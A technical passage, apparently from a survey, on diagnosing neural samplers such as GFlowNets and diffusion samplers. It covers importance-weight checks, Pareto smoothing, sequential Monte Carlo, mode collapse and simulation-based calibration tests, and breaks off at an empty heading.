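The formula for ESS is based on variance, which a few enormous and very rare weights can dominate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, look at the typical error instead. They show that the number of draws required is roughly

n ≈ exp( KL(p||q) ),

provided the log ratio log(p(x)/q(x)) is concentrated around its average when x comes from the target. If the log ratio typically varies by s nats, the required number may be larger or smaller by a factor of about e^s.

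In one of their examples, the sampler counts heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The forward KL is 8.2 nats, so the rule gives about 3,700 draws. The log ratio varies by about 3.9 nats, so this figure is uncertain by a factor of about 50. A calculation from the variance gives 2.8 million draws. Judging a correction by the true ESS can therefore greatly overstate the number of draws it needs.

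The two-region example breaks the condition. Its forward KL is 1.056 nats, so the rule gives about three draws, while getting even one draw from B takes about a million. The log ratio is −0.105 for nine target draws in ten and 11.5 for the tenth, and almost never close to its average. The theorem itself remains correct, because it bounds the error explicitly. For n = exp(KL(p||q) + t) and a quantity whose mean square under the target is at most 1, the expected error is at most

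e^(−t/4) + 2 · √( probability under p that log(p/q) exceeds KL(p||q) + t/2 ).

In the example, the second term stays at 0.63 until n reaches about 3.5 billion, so the theorem promises very little before then.

A separate theorem in the same paper covers estimating the probability of a rare event. For a small relative error, the divergence in the exponent must compare the sampler with the target restricted to the event. For region B that divergence is ln(1,000,000), so the rule now gives a million draws. The condition also holds, since every object in B has the same ratio. However, a checker has to know about B to do this calculation.

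*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule with an exact condition. Over a sequence of ever harder problems, the ratio of the estimated to the true probability of an event approaches 1 exactly when p(x)/(q(x) · n) becomes negligible, where p is the target restricted to the event and x is drawn from p. This requires the expected number of the sampler's draws in the event to grow without limit. A single visit is not enough, because the number of visits is random. Estimating B's probability with a relative error of about 10 per cent takes around 100 visits, which means 100 million draws.

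Testing for convergence with the same draws is risky. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, however hard the problem is, a test based on the estimated variance will with high probability pass by some sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. They call this "absurd". Their bound on that sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem matters mainly in principle, and they have no proof for self-normalized measures such as ESS. They propose checking the largest weight's average share of the total, with a threshold such as 0.01. This worked well on the coins, but they also give a counterexample with the same structure as the two-region example, in which a single point that the sampler rarely draws holds half the target's probability. With 10,000 draws from A, the largest share is 0.0001, so the sampler passes.

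### Pareto smoothing and its diagnostic

A more refined check looks at how quickly the largest weights grow. Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest M of n weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n (300 for 10,000 weights). Under this distribution, the share of weights above a large value t falls roughly like t^(−1/k), where k is the shape parameter, so a larger k means more extreme weights. They then replace the M weights with the values the fitted distribution predicts for their ranks, capped at the largest original weight. This introduces some bias but makes the weighted averages much steadier.

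The estimated shape, k̂, also indicates when the weighted averages may be unreliable. If k is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the usual error bars apply. Between 0.5 and 0.7 the variance is infinite, but the smoothed averages were still useful in simulations. Above 0.7, they converged too slowly to be practical.

For example, suppose the sampler draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the target is exponential with a larger mean m. The shape is then k = 1 − 1/m. A target mean of 2 gives 0.5, a mean of 3 gives 0.67 and a mean of 4 gives 0.75, which is over the threshold. Vehtari and colleagues found that when the means of two exponential distributions differed by a factor of three, unsmoothed estimates still made large jumps after 100,000 draws.

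Yao and colleagues turned k̂ into a test of approximate posteriors. If k̂ is below 0.7, they treat the approximation as close enough to the true posterior and recommend smoothed weights to reduce the remaining error. Otherwise, the user gets a warning. The test needs only R and q, and multiplying R by a constant does not change the result. It is also stricter than a single ESS figure, because it uses the trend in the largest weights to predict larger ones that haven't been sampled yet.

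That prediction works when the sampler is too narrow, because some draws land near the edge of its range, where the weights are already rising. It fails when the missing region lies elsewhere, because the weights inside A give no information about B. If those weights vary only slightly, k̂ is low and the sampler passes the test despite missing a tenth of the target. On a finite set of objects, no weight can be infinite, so all moments exist. There, k̂ only describes how the weights behave at the current number of draws. In the two-region example, that behaviour changes completely the first time a draw lands in B.

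### Repairing an imperfect sampler

If the sampler covers the whole target, reweighting can often correct its errors after training. At an ESS of 26 per cent, as for the largest molecule above, about four of the sampler's draws are worth one exact draw, which is acceptable when draws take little compute. For alanine tetrapeptide, He and colleagues drew two million samples per run from DIG-IN and reweighted them. The resulting shares of the molecule's main shapes agreed to within 0.002 with long molecular dynamics simulations. This is strong evidence for the correction because the simulations didn't rely on the sampler. At an ESS of 0.004 per cent, as in the example with 1,000 parts, it would take about 23,000 draws to match one exact draw.

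A user who needs unweighted draws can resample by drawing with replacement from the sampler's output in proportion to the weights. *Pathfinder* (2021), a method for approximating posteriors, does this as its last step, using Pareto-smoothed weights. Resampling can repeat or drop existing draws but can't add new ones.

Graph samplers usually lose additional ESS because the program computes a weight for each building sequence instead of for the finished graph. In the earlier example of a graph with two arrows, a mismatched backward policy gave the two building orders weights of 33 and 100. The ESS for these weights is 75 per cent, so a quarter of the draws would be wasted even though q(x) is exactly correct.

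Sequential Monte Carlo applies the correction during construction. Choi and colleagues run it with a learned sampler. The program builds many objects in parallel, and after each step from a state s to s′ it multiplies the object's weight by

F(s′) · P_B(s | s′) / ( F(s) · P_F(s′ | s) ),

where F(s) is the network's estimate of the flow through s. If the flows and policies are all correct, this factor is always 1. When the ESS of the partial objects drops below a threshold, the program copies those with high weights, discards those with low weights and resets the weights to be equal. Under mild conditions, the final weighted objects approach the target as their number grows.

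In the 1,000-part example, resampling after every 50 parts would keep the ESS above 60 per cent throughout. The errors of the 20 stages would then roughly add up instead of multiplying. However, many final objects would share the same early steps, so they would no longer be independent, and the program would have to keep many partial objects in memory.

The method also needs good values of F. For a partial object, the ideal value is its share, under the backward policy, of the reward of everything that can be built from it. Computing this is about as hard as computing Z. If F is too low for the states that lead to B, the program will discard the few objects heading there. Choi and colleagues found that simple formulas for F gave too little weight to outlying peaks of a mixture of 40 Gaussians. In 50 dimensions, training with draws from such a scheme became unstable, but adding a learned correction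 to F made it work. Von Klitzing and colleagues describe a related failure, "mass teleportation", in which much of the probability suddenly moves to a region where the previous stage had almost none. The method also has nothing to copy in B if no partial object has entered it.

When the weights are very uneven, both Choi and colleagues and He and colleagues soften them during training by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. They choose the largest power that keeps the ESS above a set fraction. This stabilizes training but biases the weighted draws. Suppose B's true share is 10 per cent and one of 10,000 draws lands in it. The raw weights put B's share at 92 per cent, while weights softened to an ESS of 50 per cent put it at 1 per cent. An ESS computed after softening doesn't measure the sampler's quality, because the power was chosen to reach that value.

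Adding a second source of draws can fix the two-region example once someone has found B. Chatterjee and Diaconis mention Hesterberg's suggestion to sample from a mixture of distributions. If one draw in a hundred came from a source that covers B in the right proportions, and the weights used the mixture's probabilities instead of q's, the true ESS would rise from 0.01 per cent to 55 per cent. A thousand draws would include about ten from B.

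## How mode collapse arises and how it is detected

Importance weights reveal a sampler's errors in the regions it draws from, and reweighting can often correct them. Neither helps with mode collapse, where the sampler misses a region of the posterior. Because a benchmark score can be poor for other reasons, we first need to distinguish mode collapse from three other kinds of error.

### Four kinds of error

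A sampler can miss a region, visit every region but in the wrong proportions, get the relative probabilities inside a region wrong, or waste draws on objects with almost no reward. The table applies each error to the two-region target, where A holds 0.9 of the probability and B holds 0.1. "TV over regions" compares only how the draws split between A and B, and ignores draws outside both.

| Error | What the sampler does | TV | TV over regions | ESS from 1,000 draws |
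|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing region | Gives B one millionth | 0.10 | 0.10 | Almost always 100% |
| Wrong weight | Gives B 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 84% |
| Wrong shape | Draws all objects in A equally often, though half of them should be three times as likely as the rest | 0.23 | 0 | 82% |
| Poor objects | Spends a fifth of its draws outside A and B | 0.20 | 0 | 80% |

Of these errors, only a missing region leaves the weights equal. A benchmark that measures only how samples are split between regions will detect this error, but it will give a perfect score to a sampler whose distribution has the wrong shape or that produces too many poor objects.

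### Too many poor objects

An untrained network spreads its probability over a huge number of objects, most of which have low reward, so training has to move that probability to the few with high reward. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) found that training often doesn't move enough of it. On five tasks, they compared the average reward of the sampler's draws with the average reward under the target, as the accuracy score does.

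Trajectory balance reached the target average on three tasks, though one of them took about 46,000 training rounds. It stopped at 98 per cent of that average on eight-letter DNA strings and at 78 per cent on ten-letter ones. In the eight-letter task, the network had drawn 800,000 strings during training, 12 times the number of possible strings. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier molecule experiment in which log q(x) rose by only 0.58 for each unit of log R(x). At that slope, an object with 1,000 times the reward of another is only about 55 times as likely to be sampled.

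Part of their explanation concerns the order in which a network builds an object. In a simplified model of trajectory balance, they find that building orders that already carry more flow come up more often in training and gain still more, a "rich gets richer" process. The network may then send little flow through a fragment that many good objects share, which makes it harder for the network to generalize to good objects it hasn't seen.

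In *Local Search GFlowNets*, Kim and colleagues later trained networks for 2,000 rounds on eight-letter DNA strings, with extra replay of high-reward objects. Trajectory balance reached 86 per cent of the target average, and adding local search raised this to 97 per cent. But local search slightly lowered detailed balance's score on two of the six tasks. The lower scores on 14-letter RNA strings reported earlier also suggest that poor objects are still oversampled on harder tasks. The averages can also agree when every individual probability is wrong, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

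### Why a lost region stays lost

Suppose the two-region sampler has one adjustable number, a, the log odds of choosing B over A, and let b be the resulting probability of B. The gradients of the two divergences with respect to a are

Reverse KL: b(1 − b) · (a − ln(0.1/0.9)) ≈ −0.000012

Forward KL: b − 0.1 ≈ −0.1

for b equal to one millionth. Both are negative, so minimizing either divergence would raise B's probability, but the gradient of forward KL is about 8,600 times as large. Most samplers train on reverse KL anyway, because forward KL requires draws from the target.

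Trajectory balance has the same problem if the network trains on its own draws. With a fixed backward policy, its average gradient for the forward policy is exactly twice that of reverse KL, since both average the same log ratio multiplied by the gradient of log P_F(τ). In practice, nearly every batch lacks B, so the tiny average correction comes from a few rare batches. If one training object in a hundred came from B, the average gradient would be 10,000 times as large.

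How does B's probability get so low in the first place? *Boosted GFlowNets* gives one reason, which is that some regions are harder to reach. The paper splits the average loss into two parts, each weighted by how often training visits the region:

average loss = Q(A) · (average loss in A) + Q(B) · (average loss in B),

where Q is the training distribution. The network usually fits the easy region A first. The remaining loss then comes from B, multiplied by a very small Q(B). In the paper's experiments, an agent makes exactly 30 moves on a grid of 31 by 31 cells. If it chose among its five options at random, it would typically end three or four cells from its starting point along each axis, while the edges are 15 cells from the centre. Distant regions would therefore provide almost no training signal from the start.

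A network can also fit the first regions it finds and then adapt poorly to regions discovered later. Kim and colleagues consider this "primacy bias" the main cause of collapse in diffusion samplers. They periodically restart the network from random parameters but keep the stored samples and the estimate of log Z. On a target with many peaks, this worked better than continuing to train the old network, which suggests that the old parameters contributed to the collapse.

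### Losing peaks the sampler already covered

*No Trick, No Treat* (He et al.) uses a two-dimensional mixture of 40 Gaussian peaks to test whether collapse is only a failure to discover regions. It reports three metrics rather than a peak count: the ELBO; the EUBO, which rises steeply when a sampler misses peaks; and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples that is close to zero when both come from the same distribution.

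A diffusion sampler called DDS, trained on reverse KL, covered the mixture well when its network received the gradient of the target's log density. Its EUBO was 0.49, compared with 28.5 without the gradient. Trajectory balance and the log-variance loss, which measures how much the log ratio varies between trajectories, did little better without the gradient, with EUBOs of 23.0 and 16.3. Giving the network the log density instead of its gradient did not help. The draws had covered all 40 peaks before training, so the samplers lost peaks during training that they could already reach.

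He and colleagues then trained two samplers with the gradient and copied each one's behaviour into a network without it. They continued training the copies with different losses:

| Sampler | Further training | MMD | ELBO | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | None | 0.121 | −0.88 | 0.64 |
| | Reverse KL | 0.333 | −1.14 | 3.03 |
| | Log-variance | 0.014 | −0.53 | 0.44 |
| | Trajectory balance | 0.015 | −0.46 | 0.45 |
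| CMCD | None | 0.079 | −0.89 | 0.82 |
| | Reverse KL | 1.827 | −3.28 | about 300,000 |
| | Log-variance | 0.036 | −0.53 | 0.77 |
| | Trajectory balance | 0.130 | −0.77 | 1.20 |

Further training with reverse KL made both DDS and CMCD worse, and one of them collapsed badly. The log-variance loss improved both. Trajectory balance improved DDS, but improved only the ELBO for CMCD. Trajectory balance and reverse KL gave different results, which is a little surprising because their average gradients are proportional when both losses use the sampler's own draws. The difference may come from noise in the estimated gradients. A sampler that once covered the whole target can lose part of it during further training, so a checker should test the final network, not an earlier version.

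### Too many peaks to count

The 64-dimensional Manywell target consists of 32 independent double wells, each with two peaks. The target therefore has 2³² peaks (about 4.3 billion), and no practical batch of draws could visit them all. For the 128-dimensional version, Kim and colleagues compared 10,000 draws with exact samples in two-dimensional plots.

Plots of two coordinates can look right even when half the peaks are missing. Suppose a sampler only produces combinations with an even number of coordinates in the right-hand well, in the correct relative proportions. Any two coordinates would still show all four combinations at almost exactly the right frequencies, although the total variation distance would be 0.5. The evidence upper bound (EUBO) is better evidence because it uses the probability of the whole object. For a sampler trained with trajectory balance on its own samples, the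 EUBO was 854 in 64 dimensions, while the true log Z is at most about 337.

### Weighing the modes of a spin model

*Fixed-Point Neural Samplers on Discrete Spaces* (He et al., October 2026), the source of the earlier Ising results, measures lost modes most directly. It uses the TV distance between the sampler's shares of the known modes and the correct shares. The paper also tests the Potts model, in which each of 256 sites takes one of three states and tends to match its neighbours. At low temperature the target has three equally probable modes, one for each state. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

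| Sampler | TV over the three modes | Error in log Z |
|---|---|---|
| MDNS | 0.667 ± 0.000 | 1.09 |
| PDNS | 0.444 ± 0.157 | 0.63 |
| DASBS | 0.441 ± 0.223 | not available |
| DASBS, memoryless | 0.584 ± 0.118 | 0.81 |
| LEAPS | 0.032 ± 0.011 | 7.69 |
| DIG-IN (their own) | 0.014 ± 0.011 | 0.009 |

MDNS lost two of the three equal modes in every run, because its error was 2/3, which is the error of a sampler that keeps only one. PDNS's mean error and standard deviation are exactly what we would get if one run kept one mode and the other two runs each kept two. Its errors in log Z fit the same pattern. LEAPS covered all three modes in nearly the right proportions, but its large error in log Z means that its probabilities within the modes were badly wrong.

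All six samplers had errors below 0.01 at high temperature, where the target has no separate modes. A good result at one temperature is therefore poor evidence of accuracy at another. Similarly, if a network takes a data set as its input, a good result on one data set is poor evidence about others, because the posterior may have one mode for some data sets and several for others.

He and colleagues also trained single networks to cover a range of temperatures and external fields, which favour one state over the others. They report low errors over the modes across the whole range. This is weaker evidence for the Ising model than for the Potts model because, except at very weak fields, the Ising sampler only has to pick the right mode. On their lattice of 2,500 spins, a field of 0.01 at the lowest temperature already favours one mode by about 32 nats, and the fields go up to 0.1. The strongest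 Potts field favours a mode by only about 7.5 nats.

### Small peptides

A molecule's modes aren't known in advance, so researchers plot two angles of a peptide's backbone, treat the clusters as its main shapes, and take the correct share of samples in each cluster from a long simulation, as in the earlier test of DIG-IN on alanine tetrapeptide. For the smaller alanine dipeptide, Kim and colleagues found that samplers trained on reverse KL or trajectory balance failed to reproduce the simulated plot. Adding exploration and local search to trajectory balance did not fix this.

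The paper's own method, SGDS, did reproduce the plot, but its ELBO and EUBO differed by about 17,000 nats. Some of this gap arises because the bounds are loose for diffusion samplers. Still, the molecule has 22 atoms, and a plot of two angles does not show errors in its other coordinates. Reproducing the plot is good evidence only that the sampler reaches the molecule's main shapes.

### Finding a region that nobody has listed

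A posterior over causal graphs or scientific theories has no list of modes and often no trusted simulation. A checker can still take good objects from another source, such as an expert or an optimizer, and compute their importance weights. In the two-region example, the log weight of any object from B is 11.6 nats higher than that of any object from A.

One such object proves that the sampler has some relative probabilities wrong, though the region around it may hold too little probability to matter. The checker can get a lower limit on the missing share by collecting more objects. Let Ẑ be the average weight of the sampler's draws, which estimates the total reward of the part it covers. Let r be the total reward of the distinct objects that the checker has found and the sampler practically never draws. Since Z is at least Ẑ + r,

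missing share ≥ r / (Ẑ + r),

apart from sampling error in Ẑ. If r is a twentieth of Ẑ, at least 4.8 per cent of the target is missing. This works well when a few objects hold much of the missing probability. If B consists of billions of objects with small rewards, no list will add up to much. It also assumes that the other source searches differently from the sampler. An optimizer that starts from the sampler's best draws will probably stay in A.

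Another option is to train several samplers and compute each one's weights on the others' draws. This works only if the samplers don't all miss the same regions. The comparison would probably have worked in the Potts experiment. If each of the three MDNS runs collapsed onto one of the three modes at random, the chance that all of them collapsed onto the same one is 1/9. But random collapse is plausible there only because the modes are equivalent. On the ring-shaped target in *Boosted GFlowNets*, six single networks had nearly identical errors, with a standard deviation below 1 per cent of the mean, and the paper's illustration shows a single network covering only the nearest mode. When the building process favours one region, agreement between runs is weak evidence that they cover the target. Comparing samplers that build objects in different ways or start from different places would be better.

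If the target has a known symmetry, the checker can apply it to the sampler's own draws. Without an external field, flipping every spin in an Ising configuration leaves the reward unchanged, so a correct sampler gives both versions the same probability. A single flipped draw would reveal that a sampler has lost one of the two modes. A similar test works for causal graphs, because reversing certain arrows often leaves the likelihood unchanged, as with X → Y and Y → X in the opening example. The rewards don't have to be equal, since the checker can compute both and compare weights. But this check finds B only if a known transformation leads from A to B.

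The checker can also run long Markov chains. Parallel tempering runs several chains at different temperatures and occasionally swaps their states. The hot chains sample from a flattened target, so they move easily between modes, and the swaps carry states from those modes to the cold chain. On the 40 Gaussian peaks, *No Trick, No Treat* found that running parallel tempering and then fitting a network to its samples took several orders of magnitude fewer evaluations of the target than almost all the neural samplers. Running chains may therefore be practical even for someone who ultimately wants a network.

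Chains can miss narrow regions, however. Suppose A consists of 900,000 objects with a reward of 1, and B is a single object with a reward of 100,000. B holds a tenth of the target's probability. At the highest temperature, where all objects are equally likely, B comes up about once in 900,000 draws. At twice the original temperature, where every reward is replaced by its square root, B has only 0.035 per cent of the probability. Unless the objects around B have somewhat higher rewards that lead the chain towards it, the chain will find B only by chance. Several chains that start far apart and agree are better evidence than one long chain, but they could all miss a region like this.

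### Whether the remedies improve coverage

Many papers claim better exploration, but not all of them measure coverage. Kim and colleagues describe the rebuilding step in *Local Search GFlowNets* as exploration within a mode. This step should help a sampler that draws too many poor objects, and the average rewards above suggest that it does, but those averages aren't evidence that the sampler has recovered lost regions. With Shen and colleagues' combined changes, the sampler found 867 high-reward molecules by round 10,000, compared with 140 for ordinary trajectory balance. This count doesn't show whether the sampler draws each kind of molecule as often as it should.

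For Manywell, the gap between EUBO and ELBO is a better indicator, though it also includes errors within regions. "Local search" here means short MCMC runs started from the sampler's own draws, while SGDS starts its chains independently of those draws.

| Training | Gap, 64 dimensions | Gap, 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance alone | 544 | 786 |
| With local search | 43 | 165 |
| With local search and exploration | 41 | 109 |
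| SGDS | 16 | 70 |

Search makes a large difference, and independent search works best. It also used only 20 million energy evaluations, compared with 290 million for the two local search variants. Exploration by itself helped very little. Among samplers that received the gradient of the log density, adding exploration changed the gap from 45.5 to 45.4 in 64 dimensions.

Boosting freezes the first network, multiplies its learned normalizing constant by q(x) to calculate how much of each object's reward it already accounts for, and trains a second network on the remainder. The final sampler picks a network with probability proportional to its learned constant and draws from it. In the two-region example, the first network accounts for all of A's reward, so only B's is left. If the second network finds B, its constant will be 0.1 Z, which is also an estimate of how much reward the first network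 missed.

The experiments in *Boosted GFlowNets* used grids on which the exact target is known. The reported distances appear to be averages over the 961 cells, and on that reading the approximate TVs are:

| Target | One network | One network, exploration noise 0.3 | Three boosted networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Two moons | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Eight Gaussians | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

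This is evidence of better coverage on the rings and moons. On the eight Gaussians, boosting helped less than adding noise to a single network, and it still got most of the target wrong. The paper's peptide experiment counts distinct sequences with high predicted activity, so it can't show whether boosting improves coverage. Even by that count, one version of boosting did worse than a single network at a noise level of 0.3, finding 163 sequences against 4,958.

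DIG-IN's good results on spin models come from a different kind of training signal. For each site, the program computes the target's exact probability of each possible state with the other sites held fixed. These labels are precise and take little compute, but they contain no direct information about the relative weights of distant modes, because changing one site rarely moves between modes. He et al. acknowledge that fitting exact local labels on a biased set of draws may not recover the target. They therefore add softened importance weights and prove that the procedure converges under ideal conditions, including exact averages over all the sampler's possible draws. With finite batches, those weights can correct B's share only after B has appeared among the draws.

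## Calibration tests on simulated data

With simulated data, a checker can look for a lost region without knowing where it is. The value that generated a data set is an exact sample from that data set's posterior, so it will sometimes lie in a region that the sampler has lost. Calibration tests compare such values with the sampler's draws over many data sets. They measure an average over those data sets, but most users care about only one.

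### Calibration and accuracy

A sampler is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies over repeated simulations, so that events it gives a 90 per cent probability happen 90 per cent of the time. Interval coverage applies this idea to credible regions. A 90 per cent credible region is a set to which the sampler gives 90 per cent probability, and its coverage is the fraction of simulated data sets for which it contains the true value.

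The exact posterior has correct coverage, but some very poor samplers do too. Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe y, which is θ plus normal noise of variance 1. The posterior is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so its central 90 per cent interval is y/2 ± 1.16. A sampler that ignores y and draws from the prior always gives the interval from −1.64 to 1.64. This interval also contains the true value in 90 per cent of simulations, because the true values come from the same prior. Its errors cancel out across data sets. For example, the interval's posterior probability is 98 per cent when y is 0 but only 58 per cent when y is 3.

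*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that even exact inference is generally calibrated only when averaged over the prior. In the same model, the exact 90 per cent interval contains the true value 98 per cent of the time if θ is 0, but only 25 per cent if θ is 3. Poor results at one hand-picked true value therefore do not prove that the sampler is bad.

### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turned the comparison into a standard procedure, usually shortened to SBC:

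1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set y from θ*.
3. Give y to the sampler and draw L samples.
4. Choose a test quantity f, such as one of the parameters, and count the samples whose f is lower than that of θ*. This count is the rank of θ*, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat for N data sets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler is exact, θ* and the L samples are L + 1 independent draws from the same posterior. Sorting them by f therefore gives θ* each of the L + 1 possible ranks with probability 1/(L + 1), whatever the model or the shape of the posterior. With 99 samples, each of the 100 possible ranks should come up in 1 per cent of the simulations.

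This argument assumes that no two values of f are equal, which is rarely true for graphs. If f is the number of arrows, many sampled graphs will tie with the true one. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) solves this by placing the true value at random among its ties. If 40 samples have fewer arrows than the true graph and 30 have the same number, the program picks the true graph's rank at random from 40 to 70.

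The shape of an uneven histogram helps to diagnose the error:

| Histogram of ranks | Usual cause |
|---|---|
| High at both ends (∪) | The samples are too narrowly spread |
| High in the middle (∩) | The samples are too widely spread |
| Rising to the right | The sampler's values of f are too low |
| Falling to the right | The sampler's values of f are too high |
| Spikes at the ends | Successive samples are correlated, as in MCMC |

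Samples that are too tightly clustered often all lie on the same side of the true value, so the true value's rank is 0 or L. An amortized sampler makes each draw independently, so correlation between draws can't cause a spike in its histogram. A spike at one end may instead come from the sampler missing a region where f is unusually high or low.

A histogram may look flat because too few simulations were run. Talts and colleagues tested INLA, a fast approximation, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. With 1,000 simulated data sets, every bar stayed within the range expected by chance, but a cumulative plot of the same ranks showed slightly more low ranks than expected.

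### Coverage of whole regions and TARP

A rank histogram covers one quantity at a time, while a posterior may have hundreds of variables. Expected coverage tests use a region in the full space, usually the smallest one that holds a given share of the sampler's probability. To check whether the true value lies in the 90 per cent region, the program computes the sampler's density q at the true value and at each sample. The true value is inside if more than a tenth of the samples have a lower q. This is the same as SBC with q as the test quantity.

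This test can detect a region that the sampler misses. Suppose the sampler misses B on every data set and gives each object in B a lower probability than any object in A. Its 99 per cent region then contains 99 per cent of A and nothing from B, so its coverage is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 per cent. But Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* that a sampler that returns the prior also passes.

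Lemos and colleagues propose a test called TARP (tests of accuracy with random points), which also works for diffusion models and other samplers whose q is unavailable. For each simulated data set, the program picks a reference point and finds the share of samples that are closer to it than the true value is. For an exact sampler, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for the same reason that SBC ranks are.

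A sampler matches the posterior if it passes the test at every credibility level and for every rule that picks the reference point from the data. This theorem assumes continuous densities and a sampler that gives some probability to every place where the posterior does. In practice, a checker can try only a few rules, and the choice matters because a sampler that returns the prior still passes if the reference points don't depend on the data. Its samples and the true values then have the same distribution relative to the reference point. In the normal example, using y itself as the reference point would expose this sampler, because the true value would be closer to y than a draw from the prior about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a draw from an exact sampler.

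### Test quantities that use the data

Modrák and colleagues showed that SBC can detect a sampler that returns the prior, which many researchers had believed impossible. Such a sampler passes if the test quantity f depends only on the parameters, but it can fail if f also depends on the data. Modrák and colleagues recommend the likelihood of the simulated data as a default f. In the normal example, the likelihood increases as θ gets closer to y, so its ranks contain the same information as TARP with y as the reference point.

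They tested this on a model with two unknown means and a correlation of 0.8, using samplers with deliberate errors:

| Error | Ranks of the two parameters | Ranks of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the prior | Pass | Fail after a handful of simulations |
| Ignores one of 3 data points | Pass | Fail after about 20 simulations |
| Ignores one of 20 data points | Pass | Only a small deviation after 1,000 simulations |
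| Leaves out the correlation between the means | Pass | Fail relatively quickly |

For the sampler that ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of that point alone revealed the error much sooner. The last row resembles the earlier example of a sampler that gets the probability of each arrow right but combines the arrows incorrectly.

Modrák and colleagues also identify a test quantity that detects every possible error, given enough simulations and samples. It is the ratio of the true posterior to the sampler's distribution, p(x)/q(x). They call it impractical because it requires the exact posterior density. But they prove that applying an increasing function to a test quantity f doesn't change the test's result, even if the function differs between data sets. Multiplying p(x)/q(x) by each data set's Z is such a transformation, and it gives the importance weight. A checker who can compute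 R and q can therefore run the test without knowing Z.

The likelihood is easier to compute than the weight but can be slow to reveal some errors. In one of their case studies, based on a discussion among users of the statistics program Stan, an exponent in a formula was off by one. Using the prior density as the test quantity exposed the error quickly, while using the likelihood took much longer. Testing many quantities isn't a complete solution, because each additional one raises the risk of a false alarm.

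### How many simulations it takes to find a lost region

Suppose every simulated data set has a posterior like the one in the two-region example, and the sampler misses B every time. The true value then lies in B in one simulation out of ten on average, so 29 simulations have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one true value in B.

To notice it, the checker needs a test quantity that separates B from A. The importance weight works because it is about 100,000 times larger for an object in B than for one in A, so the true value ranks above all the samples. If A and B differ only in the direction of one arrow, the number of arrows may have the same distribution in both regions. Its ranks would then stay uniform no matter how many data sets the checker simulated.

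Drawing more samples per data set also reduces false alarms. With 99 samples from an exact sampler, the true value ranks above all 99 in one simulation out of 100, so 29 simulations have a 25 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. With 9,999 samples, that chance falls to 0.3 per cent.

A sampler that misses B on only one data set in a thousand, and is exact on the others, is much harder to detect. The true value then lies in a lost region in one simulation out of 10,000, and it takes about 30,000 simulations to have a 95 per cent chance of producing one such case. Even then, the histogram hardly changes. With 9,999 samples per data set, an exact sampler would put the true value at the top three times in 30,000 simulations on average, and this sampler six times. The coverage of its 99 per cent regions would be 98.99 per cent, and distinguishing that reliably from 99 would take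 about four million simulations. The failure would be much easier to recognize from the size of the weights than from their ranks, but only once a simulation had produced a true value in the lost region.

### Tests for a particular data set

An exact sampler has uniform ranks within any group of data sets, as well as over all of them. Modrák and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the ranks of f are uniform within every possible group, the sampler's distribution of f is correct. One could therefore split the simulations by some feature of the data and draw a rank histogram for each part. Modrák and colleagues did this for the sampler that returns the prior, separating data sets with high averages from those with low averages. Both histograms were strongly uneven, although the combined one was flat.

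They don't recommend splitting as a general method, because each part has few simulations and the number of tests grows, but they consider it practical when only one kind of data set is of interest. If the data sets on which a sampler misses B share a recognizable feature, a checker can simulate data sets from the prior, keep 29 with that feature and test the sampler on those. For a feature that occurs once in a thousand data sets, this takes about 29,000 simulator runs but only 29 sampler tests.

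No feature of the data should help predict the ranks of an exact sampler. If nobody knows which feature matters, we can search for one by regressing the ranks on the data. *CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) cites local diagnostics of this general kind, which use the probability integral transform (PIT), the share of the sampler's probability that lies below the true value. The regression can combine evidence from similar data sets, but it will struggle to detect a failure that affects one simulation in 10,000.

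Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, instead start from the observed data. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) lays out the steps. A program draws θ′ from the sampler's posterior for the observed data and simulates a new data set y′ from it. It then gives the sampler both the observed data and y′, draws new samples, and finds the rank of θ′ among them. The posterior for the observed data serves as the prior in this test, so the ranks are again uniform if the sampler is exact. One of the three case studies in *Posterior SBC* tests an amortized network for a neuroscience model. The network must accept the enlarged data set as input, which it may not have been trained to do.

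The sampler must receive both the observed y and the simulated y′. In the normal example, if y is 3, θ′ averages 1.5. An exact sampler given only y′ would have a posterior mean of y′/2, which averages 0.75, so it would look biased. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that replacing prior draws with posterior draws can make even exact inference appear miscalibrated.

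Posterior SBC concentrates the simulations where the user needs them, but it has a serious weakness in detecting lost regions. Suppose the sampler omits B for both the observed and the enlarged data set and is otherwise exact. Its output then matches that of a correct sampler for a prior that excludes B. Neither θ′ nor the new samples ever lie in B, so the ranks are uniform for every test quantity. Ordinary SBC avoids this problem because it draws its true values from the real prior. Posterior SBC would reveal the loss only if B reappeared among the samples for the enlarged data set.

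### Overconfident networks and cheaper tests

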